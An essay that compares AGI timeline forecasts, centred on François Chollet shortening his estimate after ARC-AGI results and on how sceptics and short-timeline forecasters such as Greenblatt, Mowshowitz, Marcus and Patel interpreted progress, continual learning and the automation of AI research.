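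There is a reasonable case that Chollet should move his forecast earlier. In June 2024 he doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, and o3 did it in six months. In 2026 he expected ARC-AGI-3 to take a year, and Astra also took six months. Two errors in the same direction suggest that he underestimates how quickly AI companies improve. However, both errors concern benchmarks that he designed and that companies had strong reasons to beat, while AGI in his sense requires success on tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

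Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 by mid-November, but doesn't separate them by harness. Smaller models did far worse. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can solve static puzzles evidently can't always explore a game, which supports Chollet's decision to build a different kind of test.

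The tests are also lasting less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 beat it. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% within 15 months of its release, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months. Part of the reason is that few people worked on ARC in its early years, while every major lab now reports its scores. But the trend matters because Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can still create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. He has announced ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, so he evidently thinks such tasks still exist.

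## How sceptics and short-timeline forecasters read the change

After Chollet shortened his timeline, people who expected AGI soon could cite a famous critic who had halved his estimate, and sceptics could reply that he still rejected scaling. A few people reacted to him directly in online discussions. Better-known figures, such as Gary Marcus, Ryan Greenblatt and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, took positions on the same question in pieces about AI progress in general, rather than in replies to him.

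### Direct reaction: accepting the argument but not the date

One sceptic who responded to the forecast agreed with Chollet's case against LLMs but rejected his date. These positions are compatible because the date is for AGI built with a different approach. It is right only if program synthesis is the missing piece and researchers make it work within about five years, and the sceptic strongly doubted both. People who think LLMs will scale to AGI have to reject the claim that program synthesis is the missing piece, so they can't use Chollet's roadmap to support their own dates.

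This is logically right, but if o3 was simply an LLM with more training, as Lambert argued, it is relevant to both questions. A sceptic who still accepts Chollet's 2024 argument also has to explain o3.

The sceptic also compared Chollet with three other prominent critics of LLMs, each of whom favours a different route to AGI. None of the three was commenting on Chollet.

| Researcher | Preferred route | His view of the timing |
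|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | Deep learning combined with program synthesis | About five years |
| Yann LeCun | Energy-based models, which score how well a possible outcome fits a situation | Five to ten years if everything goes well, which he thinks it almost certainly won't |
| Jeff Hawkins | The Thousand Brains theory, in which the brain builds many small models of the same thing | A few years, optimistically |
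| Richard Sutton | Agents that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning | A 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 |

At least three of the four men are wrong about the key idea, unless the answer combines several of their ideas. It would also be a strange coincidence if four unrelated theories all needed about the same few years of work. The sceptic suspected a psychological cause for the similar timelines, since a goal is most motivating when it is ambitious but within reach.

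The disagreement between the four roadmaps is a good reason to distrust any one of them, but a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late, because only one has to work. Suppose only one of the four can be right and each has a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2030. The chance that one of them does so is then 40%, even though each will probably fail. The 10% is invented, and a firm sceptic might say 1%, but the disagreement doesn't settle which number is better.

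Chollet's and LeCun's schedules are also less alike than the comparison suggests. In a 2024 interview, LeCun said his approach would take at least a decade and probably much more, which puts human-level AI in 2034 at the earliest. The length of each schedule also depends on when the count starts. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum counted from LeCun's 2022 paper on his approach and got at least 12 years, though Steven Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, disputed that starting date. Chollet was already recommending program synthesis in 2019, so by the same method his 2030 date allows 11 years, which makes it look less hasty.

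### Direct reaction: a critic's concession

Another reader had reacted months before the new forecast, when Chollet acknowledged the o3 result. This reader had expected Chollet to explain the score away, as his caveats to Patel would have allowed, and took his concession as strong evidence. The reader had thought there was a fair chance that AGI would be impossible this century, but now found a 100-year wait much less plausible.

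A concession is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the person making it. Chollet lost some of his reputation as a critic by making this one, but he also had a reason to welcome o3, which he saw as a success for the kind of approach his own company was pursuing. It would have been more telling if he had conceded that an ordinary LLM could adapt to new problems, which he still denied.

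Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice, because Chollet changed his mind in response to the o3 scores. His reaction should move someone who has already taken the scores into account only a little further. Others in the discussion were less impressed. One lost some enthusiasm on learning how much text the larger run had generated for each puzzle, and another thought calling this "scaling" was a sleight of hand.

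### Other sceptics on the same question

Many AI researchers shared Chollet's doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 experts for a report it published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Respondents chose from verbal categories and weren't asked for a date. Someone who answered "unlikely" might still have put the chance at 10% or 20%, which would be high enough to matter. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models like o3, which OpenAI had announced three months before the report. The answers don't cover other routes to AGI, so the survey supports Chollet's argument about scaling but isn't evidence for or against his date.

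Marcus also separates LLMs from AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he thought LLMs would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could. He complained that LLMs lack knowledge of the world and that nobody can really get them to reliably do what people intend.

Marcus welcomed GPT-6 Astra's use of symbolic models but thought the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also pointed out that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access to the model.

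His test was a list of ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The full list, which gleem discusses in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, ranges from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is obviously relevant to that task, although "almost any" game covers far more than ARC's small ones.

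gleem objected that most people would find the tasks hard and that nobody uses them to measure human intelligence. That seems fair for the Nobel-level discovery, which almost no human could make. It is less of a problem for the film and the video game, where failure would show that an AI lacked something ordinary adults have.

### Learning on the job

Patel, who interviewed Chollet for the August forecast, had set out his own main doubt two months earlier. Patel (2025) argued that big companies were failing to transform their work with LLMs because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were old-fashioned. He blamed this difficulty largely on the models' lack of continual learning.

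A new bookkeeper might notice in the first week that one client always sends invoices with the wrong tax code. By the third month, the bookkeeper would correct them automatically and have picked up hundreds of similar habits. An LLM can make the same correction while the information is in its context, but its weights don't change as it works, so in the next conversation it has to rely on whatever notes the software has saved.

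The objection matters for Chollet's forecast because o3 adapted to one puzzle at a time. Greenblatt distinguishes short-run fluid intelligence, the ability to adapt to the problem at hand, from long-run fluid intelligence, the ability to learn efficiently over a longer period. He thinks AI systems are relatively better at the first. The ARC result that led Chollet to shorten his timeline is evidence about short-run intelligence, while the job of Patel's bookkeeper requires the long-run kind. Chollet plans to fill this gap with a library of programs, but the plan itself is not evidence that the library will work by 2030.

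People who expect AGI soon disagree about how hard it will be to overcome AI models' difficulty with long tasks. One explanation is that the models lack practice, because they train on an enormous amount of text and then on perhaps ten million short tasks, none of which requires learning over several days. Greenblatt partly agrees, but he thinks that people who had done only varied eight-hour school projects could probably work out how to handle a year-long one. His opponent replied that students who have written only short essays do struggle with long papers. Developers can fix the problem with longer training tasks if lack of practice is the main cause, but they may need a new method if people are better than models at learning from a few examples.

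Vladimir Nesov took a position between the sceptics and the short-timeline forecasters in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He argued that LLMs were clearly not AGI because they lacked continual learning, but that a fix based on further training probably wouldn't need larger models. He added that nobody knew how hard the fix would be, because the field had only recently recognised the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle.

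Events soon weakened the practical side of Patel's objection. Rob Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how programmers began handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. He could find no progress on continual learning that would explain this shift. His best explanation was that more scaling and reinforcement learning had made each step of a long task less likely to go wrong.

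Small improvements of this kind can turn a useless agent into a useful one, even if it learns nothing on the job. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error about 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step, the figure is about 61%.

Andrej Karpathy changed his mind in the same period. In October 2025 he thought agents would need another decade to work properly, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, had said that a decade seemed "like an eternity" for useful agents, though less unreasonable for full AGI.

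But Wiblin didn't think the agents had caught up with human workers. He cited a rule of thumb from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If a model completes tasks of a certain length half the time, it always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. More attempts help with the middle group, but a company still needs people for the tasks the model never completes. AI may therefore be able to do a lot of valuable work without continual learning but still need it to reach AGI in Chollet's sense.

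### Could AI automate research first?

Greenblatt, who built the GPT-4o entry for ARC and works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, largely agrees with Chollet about what LLMs lack. He thinks they make up for weak fluid intelligence with very broad knowledge and rules of thumb that mostly work in one field. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

Chollet expects human researchers to find the core of the solution first. Greenblatt instead expects companies to train AI systems heavily on AI research tasks until the systems can do all of that research, and then expects large numbers of them to find whatever is missing. In one discussion he gave a median of about six years for full automation of AI research and about nine years for AI to match the fluid intelligence of a top human expert. He also thought there was a 25% chance of full automation within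 two and a half years.

A critic in that discussion thought this looked circular. If finding the missing ability takes a lot of fluid intelligence, AI systems that lack fluid intelligence can't do the research. But if they can already do the research better than the best humans, it is unclear what they are missing.

Greenblatt replied that AI systems would need only a moderate amount of fluid intelligence, roughly enough to match a somewhat weaker human scientist on a project of a few months. He expected methods like today's to do the rest. About half of his case rested on extrapolating progress towards automating today's research. About a quarter each rested on the trend in fluid intelligence itself and on his expectation that a large number of automated researchers would find a way.

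The reply is not circular if the remaining discoveries are like most current AI research, which another participant described as listing 20 obvious ideas and trying them. It is weaker if AGI needs a new concept of the kind Chollet is looking for. The critic expected the need for human judgement to keep limiting the speed-up, to about a factor of two. By Amdahl's law, if a share of the work can't be sped up, the overall speed-up is at most one divided by that share. A limit of two therefore means that half the work still proceeds at human speed. If only a tenth did, the limit would be ten.

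Much of the dispute is about what share of AI research still depends on people. Wiblin reports Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, but adds that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it, so the figure doesn't measure that share.

### Opposite moves in 2025

Several people with short timelines moved their AGI dates later while Chollet moved his earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives Greenblatt's new figures, and Mowshowitz described his change in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*.

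| | Event | Earlier view | View in the second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | AGI in his sense | About 2034 | About 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 | 15% and 45% |
| Mowshowitz | AGI | No figures | Far less likely in 2025 or 2026, only slightly less likely by 2030 |

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically. That was fast, but he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce a bigger jump. He now expected it to double every 170 days, reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years. He allowed around two more years to automate research engineering, then between three and eighteen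 months to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put the automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

The release of GPT-5 that summer prompted Greenblatt to write, but he told a commenter on Redwood Research's blog that it wasn't the main reason he had lengthened his timeline. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, had also lengthened his. Kokotajlo still thought fast progress was more likely than Greenblatt did. He gave about a 35% chance that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected until it reached a month, while Greenblatt gave 10 or 15%.

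Mowshowitz explained that very short timelines had depended on large jumps in ability, and none had come. He wasn't much moved by the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They got full marks on five problems and nothing on the hardest, which was exactly enough for gold.

Forecasters can lengthen their timelines after good progress if they had allowed for even faster progress. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that progress is on a fast path, where a big jump in 2025 is 60% likely, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow path, where a big jump is 10% likely. If no jump comes, the chance of the fast path falls to (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%. Chollet, by contrast, had doubted that LLMs could adapt to new problems at all, so one clear success shortened his timeline.

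Chollet's forecast converged with those of people who had expected AGI by 2027 and moved closer to 2030, but it passed Greenblatt's, going from about a year later than his median to about three years earlier. The two were forecasting different events, which sharpens the contrast, because Greenblatt expects human-level fluid intelligence, the ability Chollet cares about most, to come after the automation of research. Chollet, a critic of LLMs, had therefore come to expect that ability sooner than Greenblatt did.

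The two camps were closer on whether AGI needs new ideas. Mowshowitz reported that the AI insiders he talked to expected to need further discoveries, though nobody knew how big these would have to be. He thought any forecast of AI progress should allow for new methods. This is compatible with Chollet's claim that scaling alone isn't enough. The camps could still disagree about how large the necessary discoveries are and whether people or AI will make them.

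By July 2026 the mood had reversed. Wiblin put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at four months since mid-2024. That is shorter than the 170 days Greenblatt had expected, but longer than the 96 days Greenblatt had calculated would be needed for AI to do month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028.

Greenblatt doesn't think such changes matter much unless they affect the next few years. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that people should do much the same things whether the median is 15 years or six, but that their plans should change a lot if the chance of automated AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. By this standard, Chollet's move from ten years to five matters mainly for how much it raises the chance of AGI before 2029.
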